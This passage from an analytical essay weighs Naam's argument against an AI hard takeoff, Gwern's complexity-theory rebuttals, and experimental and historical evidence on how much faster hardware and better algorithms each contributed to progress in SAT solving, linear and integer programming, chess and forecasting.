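The novelist Ramez Naam used similar reasoning in two blog posts about the design of artificial intelligence. He argued against a "hard takeoff", in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, until machines far surpass people within a very short time. Hertling (2014) wrote a friendly rebuttal to the posts, *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*. In the Gizmodo interview *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity*, Naam accepted that smarter-than-human machines are possible in principle but thought them much harder to build than enthusiasts believe.

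Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes both posts at length. Naam's main example is computational chemistry, which is still hard even though computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the 1950s. The reason is how quickly running time grows with the size of the molecule. If it grows with the square of the size, a trillionfold increase in computing power allows molecules a million times larger. If it grows with the seventh power, as it does for one standard high-accuracy method, the molecules can be only about 50 times larger.

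Naam was also out of date in claiming that even the fastest methods in chemistry take computing time that grows with the square of the molecule's size. The manual of Q-Chem, a quantum-chemistry program, describes how researchers in the 1990s set out to eliminate this quadratic growth and made the time for one important part of the calculation grow linearly. But the manual also supports his broader point, because while growth was quadratic, even large gains in efficiency brought only moderate gains in what chemists could study.

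Naam then supposed that designing intelligence is a quadratic problem too. He wrote that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. He seems to have assumed that a designer of intelligence I can build a mind of intelligence √I, so a designer at level 2 can build one at √2, or 1.41, which is 71 per cent of 2. But by the same rule a team at level 1 can build only its equal, which contradicts Naam's assumption that the team built an AI at level 2.

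A reader's spreadsheet, which Naam endorsed in his second post, avoids this contradiction by assuming that a designer at level 1 can build a mind at level 2. Under quadratic difficulty, a mind at level I can then build one at level 2√I. The AI at level 2 builds a successor at 2.83, which is 141 per cent of its own level, and later generations reach 3.36, 3.67 and 3.83, approaching a limit of 4. The model therefore supports Naam's conclusion that quadratic difficulty prevents runaway growth, but the AIs level off near four times the designer's level rather than declining.

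The ceiling of 4 depends on giving every generation the same amount of computing, as Naam acknowledged. If the hardware doubles with each generation, intelligence has no ceiling under the same rule, and in the long run it also doubles each generation. The quadratic rule is a guess, because nobody has measured how the difficulty of designing intelligence grows.

### Gwern's replies

Gwern breaks the argument into a series of premises: most important tasks are NP-hard or worse, people and machines can solve such tasks only when they are small, and the best problem solver can therefore handle only slightly larger ones, for slightly greater rewards. Gwern considers each premise questionable or false.

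One reply is that hardness proofs concern worst cases. The sorting method quicksort takes quadratic time in the worst case, but in ordinary use it usually beats a method with a much better worst case. Satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that meet a set of conditions, is NP-hard, but engineers routinely use programs that solve it. Gwern cites a planning problem with 417,476 variables and 92.9 million conditions that one such program solved. The Earth-sized computer could not have tried every combination of values for even 309 variables, so the program must have exploited structure in the problem.

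Accepting an approximate answer can help even more. Li and colleagues report that finding and proving the shortest tour of 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time, even with analysis specific to that instance. Gwern reports that by 2007 researchers had a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474 per cent of the optimum. On a route of 10,000 kilometres, that would be less than 5 kilometres too long. Researchers can establish this margin without knowing the shortest tour, because a separate calculation gives a length that no tour can beat, much like the upper limit on the 26 circles. Similarly, a Go program does not have to play perfectly to defeat every human player.

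Gwern also objects that complexity theory ignores constant factors. Careful programming and specialised chips can make one cubic procedure run a thousand times faster than another. This objection is strong for problems solvable in polynomial time but weak for exhaustive search. A thousandfold speedup lets a cubic procedure handle a problem ten times larger in the same time, but it lets an exhaustive search over n binary choices, which takes 2ⁿ steps, handle only about ten more choices.

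Designers can also change the problem. A self-driving car can carry laser sensors that a human driver could not use, and a warehouse can put barcodes on its floor so that robots can always determine their location. Similarly, engineers can standardise the connections between parts so that separate teams can work on each part. This turns a search through complete combinations into something closer to Ashby's component-by-component search, but it excludes designs in which the parts fit together in unusual ways.

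Part of Naam's case holds despite these replies. If solving the hardest instances exactly takes exponential time, as most researchers expect, extra hardware helps very little with them. Gwern also accepts that the last fraction of a percentage point can take enormous computation. The weak premises are that typical tasks resemble the worst cases and that a useful answer has to be exact. The premise about rewards is outside complexity theory, which can't be used to determine how much a slightly better answer is worth or whether small advantages compound.

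### What a more accurate answer costs

For some problems, extra accuracy takes very little computation. Suppose an engineer wants the angle at which a wing's lift equals the aircraft's weight. Bisection starts with one angle that gives too little lift and another that gives too much, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half of the range that contains the answer. Each test halves the error, so ten more tests reduce it about a thousandfold.

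Other problems have a polynomial-time approximation scheme, which can get within any chosen margin ε of the optimum in time that is polynomial in the problem size n, as long as ε stays fixed. Li and colleagues give n^(1 + 1/ε) as an example of such a running time. For a problem of size 1,000, each thousandfold increase in compute raises the largest feasible exponent by one.

| Operations | Guaranteed margin above the optimum |
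|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 50% |
| 10¹² | 33% |
| 10¹⁵ | 25% |
| 10¹⁸ | 20% |

A guarantee of 1 per cent would require 10³⁰³ operations, far beyond Bremermann's limit.

The set cover problem is even harder to approximate. An example is finding the fewest transmitter sites that reach every household. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time procedure can guarantee a result much better than ln n times the minimum, where n is the number of households. For a million households, ln n is about 14, so if 100 sites would be enough, the best available guarantee is about 1,400. Typical results may be far better, but the planner cannot count on that in advance.

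### A formula for design quality

Lorkowski and colleagues went further and derived a general formula for how design quality improves with compute. They argue that because design is NP-hard, no procedure can do much better than testing designs one by one. This rules out predicting whether the next design will test better or worse, since such predictions would make the search much shorter. They therefore treat the quality of each tested design as random. Many separate factors affect quality, and the sum of many independent factors tends towards a normal distribution. In their model, the final design is the best of n random draws from a normal distribution, as in blind sampling, where n is the number of designs tested.

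In slides with the same title as their article, Lorkowski and colleagues give the expected quality after n tests as approximately

μ + σγ√(2 ln n)

where μ is the average quality, σ is the standard deviation and γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. The factor γ looks like a mistake. For a million tests, the formula gives a result 3.0 standard deviations above the average, when the correct figure is 4.86. Leaving γ out gives 5.3, which is closer, and the approximation improves as n grows. With or without it, the gains diminish as they do in blind sampling.

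They tested the formula on the average fuel efficiency of commercial aircraft, which has risen roughly in proportion to the square root of time. They combined it with Moore's law, the observation that computer speed doubles about every two years. If n grows exponentially, ln n grows in proportion to time, so design quality should grow with the square root of time, as fuel efficiency did.

This agreement is weak evidence for the formula. Lorkowski and colleagues compare efficiency with time, not with the computing that aircraft designers used, and engines and materials also improved over those years. The formula includes a starting level μ, while the historical curve is a pure square root, so the two agree exactly only if μ is zero. Lorkowski and colleagues also note that the fuel efficiency of cars has risen in steps, which they attribute mainly to government regulation.

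A deeper problem with the derivation is that NP-hardness does not make the result of the next test unpredictable. In most engineering problems, similar designs get similar scores, and a designer who uses that fact can improve a design much faster than the formula implies. The formula is better read as a description of blind sampling than as a law of design.

### Algorithms against hardware

When computing time grows steeply with problem size, a better algorithm can reduce it more than any likely improvement in hardware. For a problem of size one million, replacing a cubic procedure with a quadratic one cuts the running time by a factor of about a million, if the constant factors are similar. Sherry and Thompson (2021), as summarised by Li and colleagues, surveyed 113 standard computing problems. Algorithms had improved dramatically for about 14 per cent of the problems and minimally for around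 half. For between 30 and 43 per cent, the gains from better algorithms were at least as large as those from Moore's law.

Part of the explanation may be that many algorithms have no room left to improve. Li and colleagues cite another study in which about half of the problems examined already had algorithms whose running time grows as slowly as possible. Apart from savings in constant factors, solving larger instances of those problems exactly requires more compute. Adding processors helps only if the work can be done in parallel, and it does not reduce the total number of operations. The speedup from parallelism is typically 10 to 100 times on a personal computer and up to about a million times on a supercomputer.

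Both of those studies left out approximation, which Li and colleagues added in a survey of 118 problems. Only about a fifth had gained substantially from approximate algorithms. For between a quarter and a third of the NP-hard problems, however, approximation reduced the running time from exponential to polynomial. It also raised the share of all the problems with linear-time solutions from 35 to 43 per cent. Gains were usually either negligible or enormous. One of the few moderate gains was in finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. Allowing each path to be up to two steps too long reduces the running time for n points from n³ to slightly more than n^2.5, which makes it a couple of hundred times shorter for a million points.

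These surveys cover textbook problems and count each one equally, so a designer cannot treat the percentages as odds for the next project. The surveys also measure proven worst-case performance. Li and colleagues infer that many functions learned by neural networks, which also produce approximate answers, will lack accuracy guarantees. That seems likely, but a procedure can work well without a guarantee, as satisfiability programs routinely do. Measuring such practical progress requires timing programs on real machines.

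## Experiments that swap old and new hardware and software

A swap experiment separates the gains from better hardware and better software. Researchers run a program from 2000 and a current program on both a machine from 2000 and a current machine, using the same test problems throughout. The four results show how much each change achieves alone and how much both achieve together. Comparing only the old program on the old machine with the current program on the current machine would show just the combined gain.

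Few people have run these experiments, partly because old software is hard to find and even harder to run. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) report in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* that the source code of siege, a leading SAT solver of 2003, seems to be lost and that only compiled copies survive.

### Satisfiability solvers in 1999 and 2019

Fichte and colleagues tested six programs, called solvers, for satisfiability problems. Three solvers dated from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019. In a satisfiability problem, true-or-false values must meet a set of conditions called clauses. Each clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold, such as "A is true or B is false". The old machine had a 1999 Pentium III processor running at 467 megahertz, and the new one, bought in 2019, had a Xeon running at 3 gigahertz. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes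 of memory for each of 200 problem instances. The table gives the number of instances solved.

| Solver | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| *Average of old solvers* | *53* | *80* |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCal (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| *Average of new solvers* | *94* | *191* |

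The new machine alone raised the average by 27 instances, and the new solvers alone raised it by 41. Together they raised it by 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains. The share of progress due to hardware therefore depends on which solvers are used to measure it. The new machine added 27 of the 138 extra instances, or a fifth, when run with the old solvers, and 97, or 70 per cent, when run with the new ones.

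Part of this effect comes from the time limit. Suppose an instance takes the old solver 45,000 seconds on the old machine, and the new machine and the new solver each cut the time to a tenth. Either change alone reduces the time to 4,500 seconds, which is still over the limit, while both together reduce it to 450, which is within it. A count of solved instances then shows a large joint gain, even though each improvement gives the same tenfold speedup with or without the other.

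A closer fit between new solvers and new machines may also contribute. MapleSat19 won the main solver competition of 2019 and was the best of the six on the new machine, but on the old one it solved 29 fewer instances than Glucose. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation, but they suspected that MapleSat19's data structures and strong tuning towards modern hardware were partly responsible.

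Twenty years of hardware improvements raised the number of instances Grasp solved only from 73 to 76, while siege went from 37 to 93 on the same two machines. Fichte and colleagues don't explain this difference either. Perhaps nearly all the instances that Grasp failed to solve would have taken it far longer than 900 seconds on either machine. If so, a designer using Grasp could have learned little about the value of more computing power from its results on the old machine, where it was the best of the three old solvers.

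Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms mattered at least as much as better hardware. The averages support this only narrowly. If an instance counts as solved when any solver in the group can solve it, the old solvers on the new machine and the new solvers on the old machine each solve 124 instances.

### Clause learning

The largest algorithmic advance in satisfiability came before most of the solvers in that table. Until the late 1990s, the leading complete method was backtracking, in which the solver sets one variable, works out which other values the clauses then force, sets another variable, and reverses its latest choice when it meets a contradiction.

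Suppose two clauses together make it impossible for A and B both to be true. A backtracking solver sets A to true, sets ten unrelated variables, then tries B and finds the contradiction. It makes B false and continues. If the search later fails for some other reason, the solver changes one of the ten unrelated variables and tries B again. It may rediscover the same contradiction 1,024 times, once for each setting of those ten variables.

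A clause-learning solver analyses the contradiction, finds that only A and B caused it, and adds a clause stating that at least one of them is false. This rules out every candidate in which both are true, so from then on, setting A to true immediately makes B false. The solver can also jump back past the unrelated choices instead of undoing them one by one.

The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote a plain backtracking solver and a clause-learning solver in a uniform style, without special tricks for particular hardware, and Fichte and colleagues ran them on the same 200 instances. The new machine roughly tripled the number that clause learning solved, from 31 to 98, but did not help plain backtracking, which solved 6 on the old machine and 4 on the new one. Faster hardware could still make up for the lack of clause learning in some cases. When a program simplified the clauses first, Knuth's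 backtracking solver solved 45 instances on the new machine, more than clause learning solved on the old one.

Grasp, zChaff and siege already learn clauses, so the main table leaves out most of the benefit of clause learning. It measures later refinements, such as better rules for choosing the next variable, restarting the search and discarding learned clauses that are no longer useful. Fichte and colleagues also tried two other early solvers, Satz and SATO, which solved only 9 and 19 instances on the new machine. They left both out of the main comparison. Including them would have made hardware look much less important.

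### Linear and integer programming

Satisfiability problems have conditions to meet but no objective. Linear programming, which can set the radii in circle packing, optimises a linear objective under linear constraints. Mixed-integer programming also requires some variables to be whole numbers. A planner needs this requirement for decisions such as whether to open a depot, but it makes the problem NP-hard.

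A mixed-integer solver usually begins by ignoring the whole-number requirement. The answer may include half a depot, but no valid plan can cost less. The solver then splits the problem into a case with the depot open and a case with it closed, and repeats the process in each. It discards any case whose lower limit on cost is above the cost of the best valid plan found so far. Better software reduces the number of cases, for example by adding constraints, called cutting planes, that exclude fractional answers without excluding any whole-number ones.

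Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, measured hardware and software separately. To measure hardware, they used a specialised routine for network problems that had not changed, taking exactly the same number of steps in the 2000 and 2019 versions of CPLEX, a commercial solver. In slides with the same title, they report that 16 problems took an average of 1,146 seconds on an 870-megahertz Pentium III and 56 seconds on a modern desktop processor, a speed-up of about 20. The speed-up fell to about 9 when the modern processor's other cores were busy.

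For software, they ran old and new solvers on the modern machine and compared the fastest solver from each generation on each instance. New software was about 9 times faster for linear programs and 50 times faster for mixed-integer programs. Multiplying by the 20-fold hardware speed-up gives total speed-ups of about 180 and 1,000 times.

The total speed-up for mixed-integer programs is less certain than the two factors behind it. Koch and colleagues couldn't run the new solvers on the old machine, so one of the four combinations is missing, and they measured the twentyfold hardware gain on linear problems. The new solvers could also use eight cores, which the old mixed-integer solvers could not, so some of the fiftyfold software gain may come from hardware. For nine instances, they timed old solvers on the old machine against new solvers on the new one, and the speed-up ranged from 33 to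 43,725. The largest speed-up was on an instance that took 28,354 cases with the old solvers and one with the new.

The factor of 50 also covers only the 105 mixed-integer instances, out of 339, that both generations could solve within 24 hours. In the most recent collection of test problems, the old solvers failed to solve 149 of 240 instances within 24 hours on the modern machine, while the new solvers took 104 seconds on average for those 149. Koch and colleagues refuse to call this an 830-fold speed-up, because nobody knows how long the old solvers would have needed. If each failure is counted as taking exactly the time limit, the estimated speed-up for the collection is 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit.

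Their data also contain a direct test of extra computing with the software held fixed. The old solvers solved only 14 more instances in 24 hours than in two. Koch and colleagues infer that faster machines mostly shorten the time needed for problems that were already solvable, while new algorithms make more problems solvable. For linear programs, however, the old solvers eventually solved almost everything the new ones could, given enough time and memory.

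Better software can also reduce the benefit of newer hardware. Processor makers now add cores more than they add speed, and a solver uses extra cores mainly to examine many cases at once, but better software leaves fewer cases to examine. The old solvers solved 2 of the 339 instances without splitting them into cases, and the new ones solved 25 that way. Extra cores help little on such instances. Among the 13 hardest instances the new solvers could solve, a single-core program was the fastest on four.

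Other estimates of software progress are far larger. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold speed-up for mixed-integer solvers between 1991 and 2015 on fixed hardware. The estimates cover different periods. They also treat hard instances differently, which can greatly change the result. Koch and colleagues mention an earlier comparison of the 1997 and 2002 versions of CPLEX in which the average speed-up was 12 over all instances but 528 over those that had taken the older version more than 27 hours. The people measuring progress may also have a stake in the result. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes a benchmark in which linear programming software improved faster than Moore's law for 21 years, and notes that the chief executive of a solver company designed it.

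### Solvers for graphics processors

In 2020, as far as Koch and colleagues knew, no leading solver used graphics processors. These processors have thousands of simple cores that perform the same operation on different numbers at once. Lu and Yang (2025), in *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions*, explain why the standard algorithms made poor use of them. The simplex method, which dates from 1947, moves from one corner of the set of feasible solutions to the next, and each move depends on the one before. Interior-point methods, the main alternative, take fewer steps, but each step requires solving a large system of equations, and much of that work is also sequential.

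A third algorithm, the primal-dual hybrid gradient method, keeps a provisional plan and a price for each constraint. In each round it shifts the plan towards lower cost at the current prices, then raises the price of constraints that the plan violates and lowers the price of those with room to spare. It may need a great many rounds, but each consists mostly of multiplying a table of numbers by a list, and thousands of cores can work on different rows at once. Lu and Yang tested this multiplication, along with operations that older methods rely on, on 383 problems. The graphics processor's advantage grew steadily with problem size for the multiplication, but it was irregular for one of the older methods' operations and close to nil for another.

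*Accelerating a Linear Programming Algorithm on AMD GPUs* (2025) dates the method to 2011 and reports that an early version for graphics processors could compete with commercial solvers on certain classes of large problems. The method's simple steps had been available for years, but the new hardware made them much more attractive. The gain cannot sensibly be divided between hardware and software, because the old algorithms gain little from the new chip and the new algorithm was less competitive without it.

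Software continued to improve once the hardware was in place. *cuPDLPx* (Lu, Peng and Yang, 2025) made an earlier solver of this type 2.5 to 6.8 times faster on the same graphics processor, depending on the problems and the accuracy required. One change was to replace a search for the best step size with a fixed step, partly because the search was sequential and left cores idle. The new version solved 382 of the 383 problems to moderate accuracy in an average of 4.4 seconds. Requiring errors 10,000 times smaller raised the average to 10.9 seconds and reduced the number solved to 374. These comparisons include only solvers of the same type, so they do not show how it performs against the best simplex or interior-point software. *H-PDLP* (2026) presents another solver for graphics processors.

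### Chess engines on slower machines

Solver experiments measure how quickly a program reaches a fixed answer. Chess experiments can instead measure how well a program plays with a fixed amount of computing, which is closer to measuring how much a design improves.

The usual scale is the Elo rating, which turns results into predictions. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

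1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A rating lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. The expected score depends only on the difference between ratings, so the scale has no natural zero and applies to any contest. Course notes from the University at Buffalo use it for American football, where a team rated 1704 is a slight underdog against one rated 1722.

In August 2020, Hippke, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, asked how old a machine could be and still play chess at the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov, an Elo rating of about 2850. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997 with 30 processors and 480 special chess chips. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8, a much later program, would reach Kasparov's level on a 100-megahertz 486 processor from 1994. He restricted the number of positions Stockfish could search,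 had it play slowed-down copies of itself and older programs, and used published figures to convert the search limits into processor speeds, rather than testing it on a real 486.

His follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, withdrew part of this claim. Hippke now used measurements of how many positions per second Stockfish itself had searched on old processors. These put Stockfish at Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1997 rather than 1994, which he considered closer to reality. Chess programs of the time reached that level on home computers only in about 2006, so better software was still worth roughly a decade of hardware.

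The follow-up also gives Stockfish's rating after each of twelve successive halvings of its computing power. The change in rating varies erratically from one halving to the next, but there is a clear pattern when the halvings are grouped in fours.

| Positions searched per move | Elo rating | Gain from the last sixteenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 | 1903 | |
| 68,300 | 2802 | 899 |
| 1,092,000 | 3205 | 403 |
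| 17,476,000 | 3302 | 97 |

The average gain per doubling falls from 225 rating points at the bottom to 101 in the middle and 24 at the top. A program with sixteen times its opponent's computing power would take more than 99 per cent of the game points at the bottom and about 64 per cent at the top.

The last figure, 14 points for the final doubling, is uncertain because Hippke based it on only 100 games. An error of 20 points would be unsurprising. In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Laskos derived a rule of thumb from another engine, Houdini 3. A doubling is worth about 18,100/(ln N)² points when the program searches N positions per move, which gives 263 points at 4,000 positions and 78 at 4 million. The gain diminishes for both engines, but at millions of positions per move Houdini still gained about three times as much from a doubling as Stockfish did.

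Hippke then tried the opposite swap in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. He ran Rebel 6, an engine from the 1990s, on a modern computer against a modern version of Stockfish. Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games, so the match cannot be used to estimate the Elo gap, which can be measured only if the weaker side sometimes scores.

A more even match paired Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computing to play equally well. Good desktop processors became about eight times faster in those years, and an eightfold increase in computing raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points. That is half of the 379-point gap between the two versions in a rating list covering many engines, but 30 per cent of the 631-point gap in the Stockfish team's own tests, where versions play each other. Matches between versions of the same engine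 exaggerate differences, which also affects the table above. Hippke concluded that computing explained 30 to 50 per cent of the progress. He played only very fast games, and the share could differ in longer ones.

### Adaptation to bigger computers

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, had prompted these later tests by asking, *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* He wanted to separate three sources of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software better suited to bigger computers. A program written for a fast machine may use methods that help only after it has examined millions of positions. On an old machine it might be hardly better than the program it replaced, even though it looks far better on a new one.

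Christiano proposed two matches. The first would measure how much computing the new engine needs to equal the old engine running on the old machine. The second would measure how much the old engine needs to equal the new engine running on the new machine. If, for example, the new engine needed a hundredth of the old machine's computing and the old engine needed ten thousand times the new machine's, software would have improved a hundredfold at the task the old programmers faced. The remaining factor of a hundred would reflect adaptation to larger machines.

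Falling returns make such a difference likely. On hardware that allows only 4,300 positions per move, another doubling adds hundreds of points, so an old engine can make up a moderate deficit with a little more speed. At 17 million positions per move, making up the same deficit may take a hundred times as much computing, or may be impossible. Hippke's factor of 32 is an answer only to Christiano's second question, and only for eight years of progress. A regression of chess strength on computing power, such as the one in *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022), cannot separate adaptation from other software progress either, unless its data also include old engines on new machines.

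Trained neural networks make it harder to separate hardware gains from software gains. Stockfish has used a small one to judge positions since version 12, so Stockfish 13 benefits from training that isn't included in the count of positions per move. Christiano wanted to exclude knowledge that engines had gained from large computers, or at least to measure its influence. A commenter on his post gave the more extreme example of KataGo, a Go program with a trained network. KataGo plays at a strong amateur level on one processor core while trying a single continuation per move, and the commenter said older programs cannot match it even on large clusters. In a swap experiment, that entire advantage would count as a software gain, although training such a network on hardware from twenty years earlier would have been impractical.

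### The choice of test problems

All of these results depend on which problems the experimenters chose. Fichte and colleagues rejected a collection from the early 1990s because a modern solver finished almost every instance in less than a second. They also passed over the newest competition problems, some of which were too large for the old machine. The 200 they kept were hard enough to be interesting but easy enough for old equipment to attempt, which excluded the problems where progress had been greatest. They also tested only sequential solvers, because the old machine had almost no parallel hardware. This left most of the new processor idle, so the tests understated its benefit to parallel software.

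Koch and colleagues point to biases in both directions. People tend to submit a problem to a public collection because it was difficult, which leaves more room for improvement. But planners avoid formulations that current solvers handle badly, so those formulations rarely reach a collection. Companies have also tuned their recent solvers on the same collections used for the comparison, which makes the new software look better than it is.

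A faster proof of the optimum may also be of little use to a designer. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* notes that stopping a mixed-integer solver early still gives a valid solution and a limit on how far it can be from the optimum. If an old solver found a plan within 1 per cent of the optimum in a minute and spent the rest of the day proving how good it was, a thousandfold speed-up would save nearly a day of computing but improve the plan by at most 1 per cent.

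In all these experiments, someone had already supplied the specification. The chess rules were fixed, and each solver received a file with every variable and constraint written out. The hardest cases show how much the specification can matter. Slides by Koch and colleagues list ten problems from a 2003 collection that the solvers of the time could not handle. Supercomputers later solved two of them, and a third was solved after someone reformulated it. Another, called t1717, remains unsolved, although researchers used 103,680 processor cores on it and found several better solutions.

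## Statistics from decades of technical progress

### Five historical records

Swap experiments are possible only where old software still runs. Historical records cover more fields, including some, such as weather forecasting, where people pay for the work because they need the results. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collects figures on performance and computing power in five domains and, for each, fits a straight line that predicts performance from the logarithm of computing power.

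| Domain | Measure of performance | Change with ten times the compute | Variation "explained" | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | +242 points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | +246 points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather | Error in temperature forecasts three days ahead | −0.33 °F | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | Match to the true structure, from 0 to 100 | +6.7 points | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Share of exploratory wells that succeed | +43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

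The share of variation "explained" is called R². It is 100 per cent if every data point lies on the fitted line, and zero if the line predicts no better than the overall average. Despite the word "explained", a high R² does not mean that compute caused the improvement.

The chess data run from a 1957 program by Alex Bernstein to Komodo 13.1 in 2019. The results come from games against people until 2006, and from the computer world championship after that. For Go, the analysis starts in 1990 because earlier programmers left few records of the computing power they used. Thompson and colleagues worked out many of the Go ratings from the rank of the human opponent and the number of handicap stones.

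The weather data come from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the United States forecasting agency. Its average error for temperatures three days ahead fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. Its computing power grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. For forecasts four to seven days ahead, the gain from ten times the computing power was about the same, and R² was between 73 and 92 per cent.

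Protein folding is the problem of predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chain of units. Teams compete in a regular contest to predict structures that laboratories have measured. Contestants rarely reported how much computing they used, so Thompson and colleagues had figures for only five models after going through about 200 papers. One of the five figures, for Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 1, is a guess, set at four times the figure for a different program. With only five models, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain from ten times the compute is wide, from about 2 to 11 points.

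Oil companies use computers to reconstruct underground rock from the echoes of sound waves. Thompson and colleagues planned to study four companies but kept only BP. ExxonMobil and Total had too few data points, and Chevron's success rate jumped between 0 and 100 per cent from year to year, which the researchers found implausible.

The BP result is also fragile. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, or a little over five tenfold increases. At 43 percentage points each, these would have raised the success rate by 228 points, which is impossible. The figure makes sense only alongside a second estimate, that the success rate at a fixed level of compute fell by 14 points a year as the easy sites ran out, or 294 points over the same period. BP's computing power grew so steadily that the year alone explains 94 per cent of the variation in its logarithm. This makes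 it hard to separate the effect of compute from the effect of time, and small errors in the data could change both estimates greatly.

### Exponential compute and linear improvement

The fitted lines all have the form

performance = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

so each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount, b. In chess, a gain of 242 Elo points means that a program would score about 80 per cent against its predecessor. To gain another 242 points, its developers would need ten times as much compute again, or a hundred times the original amount.

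The computation required multiplies because of the structure of the problems. If a chess player has ten possible moves at each turn, looking four turns ahead means considering 10,000 sequences, and looking six ahead means considering a million. Each extra turn takes ten times as much computation. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes, and halving the size of the boxes in all three dimensions takes eight times the computation. The European forecasting centre reduced the width of its boxes from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016. Shrinking them by the same factor in all three dimensions would multiply the computation by nearly 13,000.

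Progress in these domains still looked steady from year to year because compute grew exponentially. NOAA's computing power rose by about 51 per cent a year, or tenfold every five and a half years. At a third of a degree for each tenfold increase, the error fell by about 0.06 °F a year. Falling hardware prices made much of this growth affordable. If prices stopped falling, every further third of a degree would require a computer costing ten times as much as the last. Thompson and colleagues therefore expect progress in many fields to slow as Moore's law fades.

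The straight line cannot continue for ever. If it did, nine more tenfold increases in computing power, or about fifty years at the historical rate, would reduce the error in three-day forecasts to zero. Some error will surely remain, if only because nobody can measure the present state of the atmosphere perfectly.

Economists usually assume a power law instead, in which performance is proportional to compute raised to some fixed power. Thompson and colleagues also fitted this form and found powers between 0.02 and 0.11. Under the power law, ten times the compute cuts the error in three-day weather forecasts by about 8 per cent. The power law fits about as well as the straight line, slightly worse for weather and better for Go, so we cannot tell from the data which is right. Under either form, ten times the compute gives a modest improvement.

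### Compute and algorithms rose together

Thompson and colleagues argue that more compute caused the improvements and was not just correlated with them. They rely mainly on engineering tests. For example, NOAA can test whether a computer twice as fast would produce better forecasts by letting a one-hour calculation run for two hours, and it uses the results in its case for funding. They also point out that organisations spent hundreds of millions of dollars on such machines, which they would hardly have done without evidence that the machines worked. They concede that chess since 1997 may be an exception, because the computers used have become cheaper and programmers may have taken less care to prove that extra compute improved play.

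These arguments show that compute helps, but not that it caused the whole gain along the fitted line. Suppose that ten times the compute, with the same software, added only 100 Elo points, and that better software added another 20 points a year. Chess computing grew by 38 per cent a year, so a tenfold increase took about seven years, and software would have added about 143 points in that time. The fitted line would show 243 points for each tenfold increase in compute, almost exactly the published figure. Compute would explain nearly all the progress in the statistical sense, but would have caused only about 40 per cent of it.

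Computing power explains 88 per cent of the variation in chess programs' strength, yet Hippke, using matches between versions of Stockfish, attributed only 30 to 50 per cent of recent progress to it. Both figures can be right because R² measures how well computing power predicts a program's strength, whereas a swap test holds the program fixed. When hardware and software both improve steadily, either one predicts overall progress well.

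The chess regression also counts some software progress as compute. It measures computing power in positions examined per second, which more efficient code can increase on the same hardware.

In the historical chess data, each doubling of compute corresponds to a gain of about 73 Elo points, however large the computer. In Hippke's measurements of Stockfish alone, the gain from each doubling shrank steeply as compute grew. The historical gains probably held steady because programmers wrote new software that could make use of each generation of machines. Thompson and colleagues conclude something similar, crediting compute together with "the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

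In Go, where R² is only 49 per cent, software advanced in jumps, such as the arrival in 2006 of Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move partly by playing out many continuations. Jumps move data points away from a smooth line, so R² may be lower only because Go's software progress is easier to see, not because compute mattered less. Hardware also contributed to the jumps. In 2008 MoGo's developers both adopted Monte Carlo tree search and moved the program to supercomputers.

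A standard check for shared trends is to compare changes instead of levels. If compute drives performance, an unusually large increase in compute should come with an unusually large improvement. Thompson and colleagues ran this check in an appendix. In chess, the estimated gain from ten times the compute fell from 242 points with levels to 93 with changes, and R² fell from 88 to 3 per cent. In Go, the gain was still 209 points, with an R² of 24 per cent. For weather, the effect remained statistically significant only for forecasts three days ahead. They call the test demanding because programmers may need years to exploit new hardware, which is a fair defence. But the results show that the very high percentages depend mostly on compute and performance rising together over decades.

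Rosetta@home, which predicts protein structures on volunteers' computers, provides a cleaner test. The group behind it kept its method fixed and used extra compute to calculate more candidate structures for each protein. According to the text of the appendix, ten times the compute improved the results by 3 per cent on the hardest proteins and by 6 to 8 per cent on easier ones. The table there gives a tenth of that, 0.3 points out of 100 on the hardest proteins, so the text probably has a misplaced decimal point. The regression on five models, which also used the hardest type of problem, had shown a gain of 6.7 points for the same increase in compute. With a fixed method, the extra compute therefore achieved about a twentieth of what the historical record suggests if the table is right, and less than half if the text is right.

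### Sutton's "bitter lesson"

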